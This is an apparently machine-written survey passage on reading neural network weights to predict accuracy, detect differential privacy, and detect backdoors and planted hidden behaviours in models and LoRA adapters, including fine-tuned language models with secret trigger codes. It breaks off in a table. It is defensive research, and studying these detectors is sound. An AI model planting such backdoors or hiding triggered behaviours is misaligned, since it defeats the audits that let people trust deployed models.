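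Training a reader on accuracy labels does not reward it for learning anything else about a network, so Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, trained a reader without labels. It compresses a network's weights into a short vector, the hyper-representation, and rebuilds the weights from that vector. Training also makes the vectors more similar for two altered copies of the same network, with neurons reordered or some weights blanked out. The team then fitted a linear predictor to the vectors for each property of interest. On the collections of Unterthiner and colleagues, these predictors reached an R-squared of 0.91 to 0.96 for accuracy, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for linear predictors on summary statistics.

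Schürholt and colleagues chose a harder property for tests on other image sets, the generalization gap (the difference between a network's accuracy on training images and on new ones). The table shows their average tau over the four image sets and over the twelve transfers between them.

| Input to the linear predictor | Same image set | Another image set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.44 | 0.10 |
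| Summary statistics | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Hyper-representation | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The learned vectors beat the summary statistics on familiar image sets but had no average advantage on unfamiliar ones. Their results varied widely between transfers, with a tau of 0.39 from objects to clothing, higher than the 0.35 on objects themselves, and −0.04 from house numbers to digits. The task is hard partly because these small networks hardly overfit, so their generalization gaps are close together and difficult to rank.

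Schürholt and colleagues also noticed a possible shortcut in the earlier collections. Unterthiner and colleagues had trained one network per setting to avoid near-duplicates, but according to Schürholt and colleagues, every network used the same random seed. Networks with the same initialisation method therefore start from related weights and end up in visible clusters. A linear predictor on raw weights reached an R-squared of 0.75 for accuracy on Unterthiner and colleagues' digit classifiers. On two new collections of digit classifiers with random seeds, such a predictor did worse than a constant guess, while the hyper-representation reached 0.86 on one of them. Raw weights seem to have predicted accuracy in the earlier collection mainly because the networks shared a starting point.

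In *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy* (2023), Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues at the University of Granada changed the architecture as well as the images. They wanted to detect from a network's weights whether its developer had used differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example by capping its effect on each update and adding random noise. Customers who receive a finished model normally have to trust the developer's claim about this. The team trained 80,000 fully connected networks and 80,000 convolutional ones on the same four image sets, using differential privacy for half of the networks, and fitted decision trees to summary statistics of the weights.

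Within one image set and one architecture, a detector that used statistics from all layers was at least 99.5% accurate at identifying private training, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used only the training settings was exactly 50% accurate, so the settings did not reveal which networks had been trained privately. Private training lowers a network's accuracy, and a detector that used only the networks' performance figures was right in 70% to 88% of cases. On other image sets, that detector's accuracy could fall below 50%. The detector that used the weights of fully connected networks never fell below 87%, so it must have relied on something more stable than poor performance.

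For transfer between architectures, Jiménez López and colleagues could use only the statistics of the final layer, because the networks had different numbers of layers. Detectors trained on convolutional networks and tested on fully connected ones were right in 78% to 88% of cases, with an average of 85%. In the opposite direction, the range was 71% to 85% and the average was 80%. The images that the detectors' training networks had learned from mattered more than the direction. Detectors trained on fully connected digit classifiers averaged 73% on convolutional networks, while those trained on fully connected object classifiers averaged 85%. Changing the image set as well as the architecture did not lower accuracy further on average. The researchers present the method as a way for third parties to certify private training. Average error rates of 15% to 20% are too high for that, but the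 results are strong evidence that private training leaves a trace in the final layer that is partly independent of architecture.

Scores for ranking small object classifiers by accuracy have barely improved since 2020, so researchers have built harder collections. The decision trees of 2020 reached a tau of 0.93, and Kozyra and Bronstein list results between 0.922 and 0.941 for seven newer readers on essentially the same task. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) covers many architectures and stages of training, and simple weight statistics are no longer enough for precise predictions on it. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticizes an existing collection of ResNet-18 image classifiers because its networks differ only in their random seed, which leaves a reader little to predict except seed noise. The paper adds four collections with deliberately varied training,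 including one of vision transformers (transformers that process images) with up to 86 million parameters and one of networks with backdoors.

### Shared ancestry

Unlike the networks in these collections, most public models are fine-tuned from somebody else's finished model. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) groups models into trees, each containing one original model and everything fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate models. Of about 250,000 models counted on the public repository Hugging Face, half belonged to 20 trees. Models in one tree share an architecture, but models in unrelated trees can share one too. For instance, the image models DINO and MAE have the same transformer design but were pretrained separately.

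Horwitz and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point matters by training two populations of 500 small image classifiers. In one population, all the classifiers started from the same network, which had been trained for a single pass over images of other classes, while in the other, each started from its own random weights. Each classifier learned to distinguish 25 classes drawn at random from a pool of 50. The reader had to predict, for each of the 50 classes, whether the classifier had trained on it, so guessing would be right half the time. A linear reader scored 84.4% on the classifiers with a shared starting point and 50.2% on the others.

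The arithmetic of a linear reader explains most of this. It multiplies each weight Xᵢⱼ by a fixed coefficient cᵢⱼ and adds up the results. If X₀ is the starting network and Δ the change made by training, then X = X₀ + Δ, and the reader computes

Σ cᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ (X₀)ᵢⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ.

Within one tree, the sum over X₀ is the same for every model, so a constant can cancel it and leave only the sum over Δ, which holds the information about training. Descendants also share a neuron order. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but usually leaves its function roughly the same, so the coefficient cᵢⱼ always applies to the same kind of connection. Across unrelated networks, the sum over X₀ varies and adds noise. A bigger problem is that neuron 7 in one network may have the same function as neuron 300 in another, so no single set of coefficients suits both. The same mechanism probably explains why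 raw weights stopped predicting accuracy when Schürholt and colleagues randomised the seeds.

Neuron order is the best-known obstacle, and a reader with built-in permutation symmetry removes it. Horwitz and colleagues doubt that it is the only one, because neurons and whole layers can play different roles in different models, in which case no reordering would make them match. A graph reader with this symmetry gave close to random results when they tried it on larger models. This is only weak evidence of other obstacles, since they had to adapt the reader to read a single layer and it scaled badly to transformers.

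The linear reader's accuracy rose when it trained on more models from a single tree, but adding models from other trees made it less accurate on the original one. It scored 84.4% with 350 models from the original tree, 75.2% with 350 more from a second tree, and 72.4% with models from four trees. Separate readers for each tree did better than one shared reader. Comparing a new model's weights with the average weights of each tree always identified the right reader in the tests.

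A linear reader for a large model is impractical, because it needs a coefficient for every weight and every possible answer. For one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion and 1,000 possible answers, that comes to about 1.4 billion coefficients, twice the size of the generator. Horwitz and colleagues therefore designed a smaller reader called ProbeX. It multiplies the weight matrix X of one hidden layer by a set of learned vectors uₗ and computes

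answer = T · Σₗ Mₗ · relu(Vᵀ Xᵀ uₗ),

where V, T and every Mₗ are learned matrices. The vectors uₗ act as probe inputs, except that they enter the network at a hidden layer. This would make little sense across unrelated networks, whose hidden coordinates do not correspond, but within a tree they do. ProbeX has about 2.5 million parameters and trains in under ten minutes on a small graphics card.

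The team tested ProbeX on 14,000 models it had fine-tuned itself. Of these, 4,000 were image classifiers from four trees, each classifier fine-tuned on 50 of 100 classes. ProbeX identified those 50 classes with an average accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 66.4% for linear readers. The summary statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues, which predict accuracy well, scored between 50% and 52% on the three transformer trees, where guessing would score 50%. These statistics are unaffected by neuron order only because they ignore which neuron a weight belongs to, and that presumably discards the information needed here.

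The other 10,000 models were versions of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 5 to 10 pictures of one class, such as a breed of dog. Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX on these to output a vector close to the one for the class name in CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. They can then identify classes that were absent from ProbeX's training by comparing its output with the vectors for their names, which they call zero-shot classification. With 30 held-out classes to choose from, ProbeX was right in 89.8% of cases, compared with 3.3% for random guessing. In a second collection, with 150 held-out classes and 5 fine-tuned models per class instead of 25, it was right in 50.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% for guessing.

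The team held out the class names and all models trained on those classes, but not the base model or fine-tuning method. Most classes in both training and the 89.8% test were animals. The result therefore shows generalization to new answers of a familiar kind, on a familiar base model. It also depended on design details that a test on familiar classes would hardly have revealed. Removing the relu function lowered ProbeX's score only from 97.3% to 95.3% on new models of familiar classes, but from 89.8% to 56.4% on unfamiliar classes. Replacing CLIP's text vectors with BLIP2's also lowered the zero-shot score to 56.4%.

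In preliminary experiments on the image classifiers, the same approach worked for familiar classes but failed at zero-shot classification of new ones. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion is easier because it has layers for taking in text, which may tie its weights more closely to language. ProbeX also cannot handle models from a new tree, so each new base model requires training a new reader on a new labelled collection.

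### LoRA adapters

Adapters for one base model avoid the problem of ancestry, since they all modify the same weights in the same neuron order. Their difficulty is the ambiguity of the factors B and A, which a rank-1 adapter for a 2 by 2 matrix illustrates:

| | B (column) | A (row) | Product BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 4) | (3, 1) | rows (6, 2) and (12, 4) |
| B doubled, A halved | (4, 8) | (1.5, 0.5) | rows (6, 2) and (12, 4) |

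At higher ranks, the columns of B can also mix with each other. For any invertible r by r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, since BGG⁻¹A = BA. A reader that takes the raw factors as input may therefore give different answers for two files that change the model identically.

W2T, the reader by Han and colleagues, obtains its standard form by singular value decomposition, which writes BA as a sum of components σ·u·vᵀ in which u and v have length 1. In the example, both rows of the table give the same single component, with output direction u = (0.447, 0.894), input direction v = (0.949, 0.316) and strength σ = 14.14. Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the product unchanged, so W2T also fixes a sign convention. Because multiplying out BA would be slow for a large model, W2T factors B into Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ into Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular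 and have length 1, and decomposes only the small r by r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ. This method gives the same result up to rounding error, and in the team's measurements it took less than 1 millisecond instead of 73.

When Han and colleagues gave W2T raw factors instead of the standard form, its scores on adapters for pictures of faces fell almost to those of readers that ignore the symmetry. GLNet, an earlier reader that builds the same symmetry into its layers, nearly matched W2T's AUROC of 0.90 on faces. On adapters for pictures of birds, W2T scored 0.74 and GLNet 0.70, and GLNet was one of the four designs that scored close to chance on emotional texts. Handling the symmetry is therefore necessary for good results on these collections, but not always enough.

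Near-duplicates also occur in collections of face adapters. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 64,974 adapters that depict only 9,256 different people. They split a sample of it at random by adapter, so the same person can occur in both training and test data, and they warn that this makes their held-out scores optimistic. Han and colleagues avoided this leak by training one adapter per person. Grävinghoff and colleagues also built one autoencoder for adapters of two different ranks, which earlier methods could not combine. Covering both ranks reduced accuracy. For rank-1 adapters, a measure of the visible difference between original and rebuilt faces rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

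The most informative test of W2T uses different adapters and a different question from those it was trained on. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B 10,000 times on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, varying the learning rate and length of training, and trained W2T to predict each adapter's accuracy. On held-out adapters its average error was 0.32 percentage points. They then froze W2T and used its internal vectors to search a pool of 1,296 adapters for four other tasks: harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and short programs (MBPP). Given an adapter for one task, the search should rank other adapters for that task at the top. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many of the first ten results are right and how high they rank. Each task makes up about a quarter of the pool, so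 a random order would score about 25.

| Task | W2T | GLNet | Raw weights, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 99.1 | 77.8 | 39.9 |
| MBPP | 88.0 | 81.4 | 24.4 |
| BoolQ | 50.8 | 0.0 | 45.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.0 | 16.7 | 33.4 |
| Average | 65.7 | 44.0 | 35.7 |

A reader trained only to predict accuracy on one task could thus sort adapters by task, at least for some tasks. ARC-Challenge is similar to the training task, so the success on MBPP is more impressive. On BoolQ, W2T was only slightly better than comparing raw weights, and on GSM8K it did no better than a random order. Transfer ranged from nearly perfect to absent across the unseen tasks, which the average does not show, and a user could not have predicted from the ARC-Easy score which tasks would fail.

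Han and colleagues also trained W2T on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on face adapters for version 1.5. Its AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.893 for a W2T trained on version 1.5 adapters. They describe the two versions as nearby base models, so the result fits the findings on ancestry but gives little reason to expect similar transfer between unrelated models.

### Mixed architectures

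Kozyra and Bronstein studied networks with no shared ancestry. They trained 1,200 vision transformers in 100 architectures, with between 0.11 and 9.1 million parameters. They used the same 12 training recipes for each architecture, combining four amounts of training data with three learning rates. For each network, the reader had to predict 60 numbers rather than a single accuracy. These were the network's average errors on 20 groups of image classes, measured separately for clean, blurred and noisy images. The split kept all 12 networks of an architecture together, so every test architecture was new to the reader.

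To compare their reader with older graph readers that need more memory, they trained all of them on 43 smaller architectures. One test used 7 unseen architectures of similar size, and another used 8 architectures with 2.8 to 9.1 million parameters, compared with at most 2.12 million in training. Within each test architecture, the readers ranked the 12 networks by average error.

| Test architectures | Kozyra and Bronstein's reader, tau | Best older reader, tau |
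|---|---|---|
| Unseen, similar size | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Unseen, larger | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The ranking thus held up across an increase in size that no theorem covers. The predicted values lost more accuracy. The squared error of Kozyra and Bronstein's reader rose from 0.22 to 0.51, though the larger networks were also harder to predict, since the error from always guessing the training average rose from 0.97 to 1.55. In experiments with a smaller version of the reader, removing global attention, which lets distant parts of the target's graph exchange information directly, lowered tau on architectures of similar size from 0.71 to 0.33. Removing the labels that mark each operation's type and position slightly reduced the squared error on those architectures, from 0.28 to 0.27, but raised it from 0.54 to 0.75 on the larger ones, so the easier test would have led a designer to the wrong choice, as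 with ProbeX.

The test networks had new architectures, but they were trained with the same 12 recipes as the networks of each architecture in the reader's training set. A reader that could infer from the weights how much data and what learning rate a network was trained with could therefore rank the 12 networks well without learning anything else about their quality. This would still be a kind of transfer, but a weaker one than judging networks trained with unknown recipes. Kozyra and Bronstein trained each reader only once, so the size of the gaps is also somewhat uncertain. They note that the collection covers one family of transformers, one image set and one task.

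### Large models and missing labels

Every example in such a collection is a network that has to be trained, which limits how large the networks can be. A 2026 survey by Han and colleagues covers collections ranging from simple fully connected networks to transformers, but the transformers that Kozyra and Bronstein trained from scratch are tiny by current standards. They also ran their reader on networks with up to 355 million parameters, but these had random weights and made-up labels, so the runs measured memory use and not accuracy. For larger models, Horwitz and colleagues and the W2T team had to fine-tune one existing base model many times, since nobody can afford to pretrain thousands of large language models for an experiment. Their collections can therefore test whether a reader generalizes to new fine-tuned versions of a known base model, but not to a new base model.

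These experiments are also limited by which labels are available. Horwitz and colleagues counted public models by ancestry, but they tested ProbeX on models they had fine-tuned themselves, because most public models have hardly any documentation to check answers against. Accuracy, training classes and private training are easy to label, since researchers set or measure them. A behaviour that a developer has hidden or never noticed has no label unless someone planted it on purpose. The W2T retrieval test comes closest to avoiding this limit, because the reader sorted adapters by a property that was not among its training labels. But an auditor using this method would already need one adapter with the behaviour to find others.

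## Tests on backdoors absent from training

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers can plant backdoors in large numbers, so they have the labels that most hidden behaviours lack. Detecting backdoors is still a hard test, because the trigger, the behaviour and the way the attacker planted it may all be new to the defender.

### Linear classifiers on weights

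Most detectors learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, fitted a linear classifier to the networks' weights. They had only a few hundred networks, often with tens of millions of weights each, so they tested each weight on its own and kept the 1,000 that best distinguished clean networks from backdoored ones. When the networks came from a common pretrained model, they first subtracted that model's weights.

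The method was also tested on six rounds of TrojAI, a competition programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Each round supplied labelled networks for training and hidden ones for testing. On five of the six rounds, which covered image recognition, object detection, question answering and simulated control tasks, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. On round 13, which involved object detection, it was 0.52, close to guessing. The test networks in that round came from a different distribution than the training networks and had different triggers. The type of task doesn't explain the failure, since the method reached 0.96 on another object-detection round. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, since the method reached 0.97 on a round with almost the same number of training networks. The best competing method scored 0.93 on round 13 with trigger inversion,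 which requires running the network to search for inputs that set off a backdoor.

A linear classifier can sometimes detect backdoors whose trigger was absent from its training. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to classify images of clothing, starting from random weights. Some were clean and others had one of two visual triggers. They fitted the linear classifier to networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With the weights in their original order, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.63. After they sorted the values within each weight matrix, which removes the effect of neuron order, it was between 0.83 and 1.00. But sorting also discards the position of each weight, which can make detection worse when the networks share an ancestor and their neurons already correspond. For one architecture in a round of fine-tuned networks, sorting lowered AUROC from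 1.00 to 0.80.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a broader check in which evaluators ran the detectors submitted to each of three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's did well on the fourth round but transferred poorly to the earlier ones. A third team's generalized more broadly with each round. TrojAI teams used trigger inversion as well as weight analysis, so overspecialisation is not limited to detectors that read weights. But Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small networks and became much less effective on large ones, where an attacker has more room to hide a backdoor.

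### Spectral statistics of adapters

A LoRA adapter contains only what fine-tuning changed, so a detector doesn't have to separate the backdoor from everything the base model learned earlier. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use the singular values of this change, which are the strengths σ in W2T's standard form. They expected a single component to dominate in a backdoored adapter, because a backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. For example, an adapter with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 is more suspicious than one with 4, 3 and 3, because the largest value makes up 80% of the total in the first and 40% in the second. Their detector computes this share and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, then combines the 20 numbers with a linear classifier.

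For each of three language model families, the team used 500 labelled adapters to build a detector and tested it on 100 new ones, half of them backdoored. The detectors classified every test adapter correctly. However, the test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training adapters, and each family needed its own detector, so the perfect score applies only to new adapters made the same way as the training adapters. The most informative statistic differed between families, and the choice of base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did.

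Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested their detector on attacks absent from its training. It computes similar statistics separately for every attention head in every layer, so that averaging does not hide a local disturbance. They used a public library of adapters and began with four attacks on models that classify news stories. They trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on the other three, alongside an older detector, a neural network that takes the raw weight changes as input.

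Both detectors scored at least 0.996 on new adapters with an attack seen in training. On unseen attacks, Z-PEFT averaged 0.872 and the older detector 0.815. Z-PEFT's scores for individual pairs of training and test attacks ranged from 0.601 to 0.996, a spread that could not be predicted from its nearly perfect scores on familiar attacks. Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth raised Z-PEFT's average on unseen attacks to 0.943. Training only on the attack that transferred best to each target would have done equally well, but a defender can't know which attack that is.

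Pitzalis and colleagues then trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, adapter ranks and LoRA variants. In further tests, they held out one rank or one variant at a time.

| Absent from training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the individual test adapters | 0.999 |
| One of the four attacks on news classifiers | 0.878 to 0.998 |
| One attack on instruction-following models | 0.635 |
| One adapter rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.960 to 1.000 |
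| Standard LoRA, or one of three close variants | 0.992 to 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts ranks during training | 0.263 |

The two low scores rose to 1.000 when the detector had seen examples of the same kind in training. With an AUROC of 0.263, the detector usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.737, but a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to reverse them. The paper's accuracies are also higher than a defender could expect, because the team set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set.

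An earlier version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which used five statistics instead of 20, averaged 0.479 on the unseen attacks. This isn't good evidence about generalization, because the detector also scored just 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks it had trained on. It did not work on this collection, which includes weights for only two of the four attention matrices.

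### Weight Oracles and the simulation of small transformers

All of these detectors learned from backdoored examples. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a reader without them, hoping that training on harmless defects would teach it to recognise suspicious weights. The reader is Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. It reads one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters, excluding token embeddings, which it doesn't receive. Each transformer takes four tokens and outputs one of ten classes.

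The reader takes in a target's weight matrices row by row. A learned linear layer turns each row, typically 8 numbers, into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the language model's token vectors. The reader then adds a learned vector that identifies the matrix. The language model receives the results in the same form as words, followed by a question in English.

Kabra and colleagues first checked whether a language model could compute with weights in this form, before asking it about defects. In the simplest task, the model had to multiply a matrix W by a vector h and name the largest entry of the result. Each training step used new random numbers, so memorising answers would not help. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the rate for guessing, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%.

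The next task was a whole MLP block, which computes

h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h),

where GELU is a smooth relative of relu. Accuracy stopped at 45%. The first term of the formula explains why. The block adds its result to its own input, so h by itself already reveals much about the output. A classifier that used only h and ignored both matrices reached 45.1%. The language model had found the same shortcut and had not learned to use the weights.

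The team solved this by dividing the work between the language model and ordinary code. For each run of the target, the language model makes five passes, each of which multiplies by one set of weights, and the code applies GELU, normalisation and the other steps in between. The simulation was 99.0% accurate on new targets. The language model had therefore learned to multiply by matrices it had never seen. But because the code linked all the steps together, the result is not evidence that the language model can follow a network's computation from input to output by itself.

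### Training on harmless defects

In the second phase, the reader learned to answer questions about roughly 4,400 targets. Some were healthy, and others had deliberate defects such as dead neurons, added noise or amplified attention weights. None had a backdoor by the team's definition, but one defect was similar, and Kabra and colleagues describe it as the nearest thing to a backdoor in the training data. They trained the targets with this defect to output a particular class whenever a particular token appeared, at any position. In the standard backdoor used for testing, a particular token at the first position produces a chosen class. Training another reader on targets without this defect would show how much of the result depends on the resemblance.

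The team used 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", with short answers from a fixed vocabulary. To detect backdoors, they asked 13 of these questions and combined how strongly the reader favoured suspicious answers over normal ones into a single score. Because the reader had been trained on the same questions, the experiment tests whether it generalizes to a new kind of target but not to new questions, even though it is a language model that accepts any wording.

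It's also unclear how much the language model contributes. A linear classifier fitted to the reader's internal activations detected backdoors with an AUROC of 0.88 in the early layers and 0.93 in the last ones, so most of the signal was already present in the early layers. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same defects would do as well.

The main test used 100 new targets, half of them backdoored. The reader averaged 0.93 over five runs with only the standard backdoor, and scored 0.81 on an even mixture of four attacks. The table compares it with two hand-made detectors. One measures the overall size of the weights, and the other measures the strength and concentration of the attention matrices that carry information between positions. The standard attack has to use these matrices.

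| Attack | Overall weight size | Attention statistics | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trigger at the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to look normal to the hand-made detectors | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the last position, largely bypassing attention | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Much weaker backdoor that works only some of the time | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistics beat the reader on the attack they suit, but they were no better than guessing on the last two attacks, while the reader scored at least 0.74 on every attack. A defender who can't predict the attack would prefer the reader. If these figures come from the same 100 targets, each attack has only about a dozen backdoored networks, so the small differences in the first two rows are weak evidence. The gaps in the last two rows are large enough to take seriously.

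For the standard attack, the paper gives two different scores for a detector of this hand-made kind. The table has 0.927, but the text gives 0.752 for the strongest detector based on attention statistics. The reader scores 0.93, which is far ahead of the lower figure but no real advantage over the higher one. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the case for the reader depends on the other attacks.

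### Why practice at simulation made detection worse

Kabra and colleagues expected the first phase to help the second. They started the reader with the simulator's input layers, which convert weight rows into vectors, instead of training those layers from scratch. This lowered the score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73.

| Attack | From scratch | From the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.889 | 0.974 |
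| Trained to look normal | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.744 | 0.566 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.774 | 0.496 |

Their explanation is that the two phases need different information. The simulator had learned to represent weights for multiplication, including how attention moves information between positions. This helps with questions about the strength of the attention pathway, which the standard backdoor increases. But most of the diagnostic questions are about properties such as the size or balance of the weights, which don't require simulating anything. The simulator's training examples were also ordinary trained networks, so its input layers were a poor starting point for judging departures from them. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, although the team did not test it separately. A designer who tried only the standard attack would have chosen the simulator's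 layers and got a reader that detects weak backdoors no better than chance.

### From detection rates to useful alarms

The share of alarms that are correct depends partly on how common backdoors are, which AUROC does not take into account. On the standard attack, the reader can detect 94% of backdoored targets if the defender accepts false alarms on 20% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 models in a repository had backdoors and these rates held there, the reader would flag about 9 of the backdoored models and 198 of the clean ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

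| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Clean | 198 | 792 | 990 |

About 9 of some 207 flags are correct, or 4.5%. In the team's test, where half the targets had backdoors, the same detection and false alarm rates would make about 82% of flags correct. For half of the flags in the repository to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1% with no loss of detection.

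Such a reader could still narrow a search. The flagged fifth of the repository contains nearly all the backdoored models, so a slower method could examine only that fifth. Reese and colleagues recommend screening with weight analysis first, then confirming the result with trigger inversion. Target size is a more immediate obstacle for Kabra and colleagues' reader. The number of weight rows grows with the target model, and the researchers expect the present design to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. They also tested only single-token triggers.

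### Language models without training as readers

The reader chooses among fixed answers, so it can flag a target but can't describe the trigger. The adapters of Goel and colleagues attempt to describe it in words. A general-purpose language model can also give free-form answers about a list of weights. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November 2026 for reading and writing weights in this way. Their model, GPT-6 Astra, could name the game that a small network had learned to play, but it could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, a task closer to finding hidden behaviour.

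Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how well a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads weights. Ahmed gave it all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters as text, without tools. It did local arithmetic well, working out, for example, that one network had stopped after about three training updates. But it often guessed what the weights meant based on well-known datasets, and it described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as one trained on photos of animals.

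In the most informative control, Ahmed reordered the ten outputs of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle images. The model reading its weights correctly found which outputs belonged together at their new positions, but named them according to the dataset's usual order, so it misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. Most of these experiments were single runs. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, likewise finds that the ability is still at an early stage.

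## Tests on fine-tuned language models with planted behaviours

A backdoor detector outputs a yes, a no or a suspicion score, but someone auditing a fine-tuned language model would also like a description of what the model learned. Researchers plant known behaviours in many models to train a reader that produces such descriptions.

### One adapter for many copies

An adapter A that makes models describe themselves learns from n fine-tuned copies M + Δᵢ of one base model M, each with one known behaviour. For each copy, researchers write a question qᵢ, such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and the right answer yᵢ. They then train A to minimise

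L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ; M + Δᵢ + A),

where yᵢₜ is token t of the right answer. In words, they add the adapter to a copy, ask the question, and measure how probable the copy makes each token of the right answer. If the answer consists of the tokens "Harry" and "Potter" and their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the copy contributes −log 0.5 − log 0.8 = 0.92 to the sum. When all copies get the same question, only Δᵢ differs between them, so the adapter can't reach a low loss unless it makes the answer depend on Δᵢ.

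The method probably builds on an ability that language models already have. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the pattern, and the models could then describe their own policy. Shenoy and colleagues found that a very small adapter is enough to make models give such descriptions more often. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. They conclude that the adapter mostly elicits information the model can already access, but do not claim that this is introspection in a strict sense.

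### New triggers, but no new kinds of fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues call their version diff interpretation tuning, where the "diff" is the difference between two sets of weights. Their main experiment uses 4,660 copies for training and 100 for testing. Each copy acts as a fan of one topic, but only when the user's message begins with a secret three-digit code. For instance, one copy compares language models to basketball stars after the right code and answers normally after a wrong one.

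For the base model Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76 out of 5 at naming the held-out topics. Without the adapter, the copies averaged 1.21 on the same question, and a language model that guessed the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers got 1.38. When the 20 questions included the secret code, which the adapter did not have, the guesses were about as good as the adapter's.

The result held under several changes to the copies. The adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character that could be anywhere in the message. It was trained only on rank-1 copies, but it also described higher-rank copies accurately. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight without a low-rank limit, was harder. Scores stayed high for Gemma3-4B but dropped for Qwen3-4B, though they remained well above the baselines.

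The method failed on a new kind of fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on 8,760 copies that had learned to write news stories. Each copy had trained on 100 stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The adapter had to state the headline the stories were based on, which never appeared in the copy's training data. They tested each adapter on the other's copies.

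| Base model | Adapter | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| | Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| | None | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | Trained on topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| | Trained on news | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| | None | 1.12 | 1.00 |

When adapters are tested outside the kind of data they were trained on, their scores are close to those without any adapter. The format of the answers doesn't explain this, because each adapter received the question it had trained on, and a language model converted its answer into a headline or a topic before grading. The researchers blame the narrow training data and suggest that larger and more varied training sets might help.

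Goel and colleagues also found a question that the method could not answer even on familiar copies. When they retrained the adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got 0 of 100 codes right for each of five base models. Random guessing would get about one in a thousand. They compare the task to analysing a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program might print "yes", but hard to find the input that makes it do so. They call this explanation partly speculative. An auditor may therefore learn from the adapter that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning how to trigger it.

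### Eight categories and a preference stage

Shenoy and colleagues tried to fix the poor transfer by using larger base models, mainly Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and adding a second stage of training. They also planted eight categories of behaviour instead of one. Their 682 models are much more varied than the 4,660 copies that Goel and colleagues used.

| Category | Models | What a model learned |
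|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | An odd habit in every conversation |
| Rare quirks | 100 | An odd habit that only 6% to 15% of its training examples show |
| Backdoors | 100 | A habit that appears only with a trigger |
| Heuristic following | 98 | A crude rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | A harmful character, such as one that plays down fire risks |
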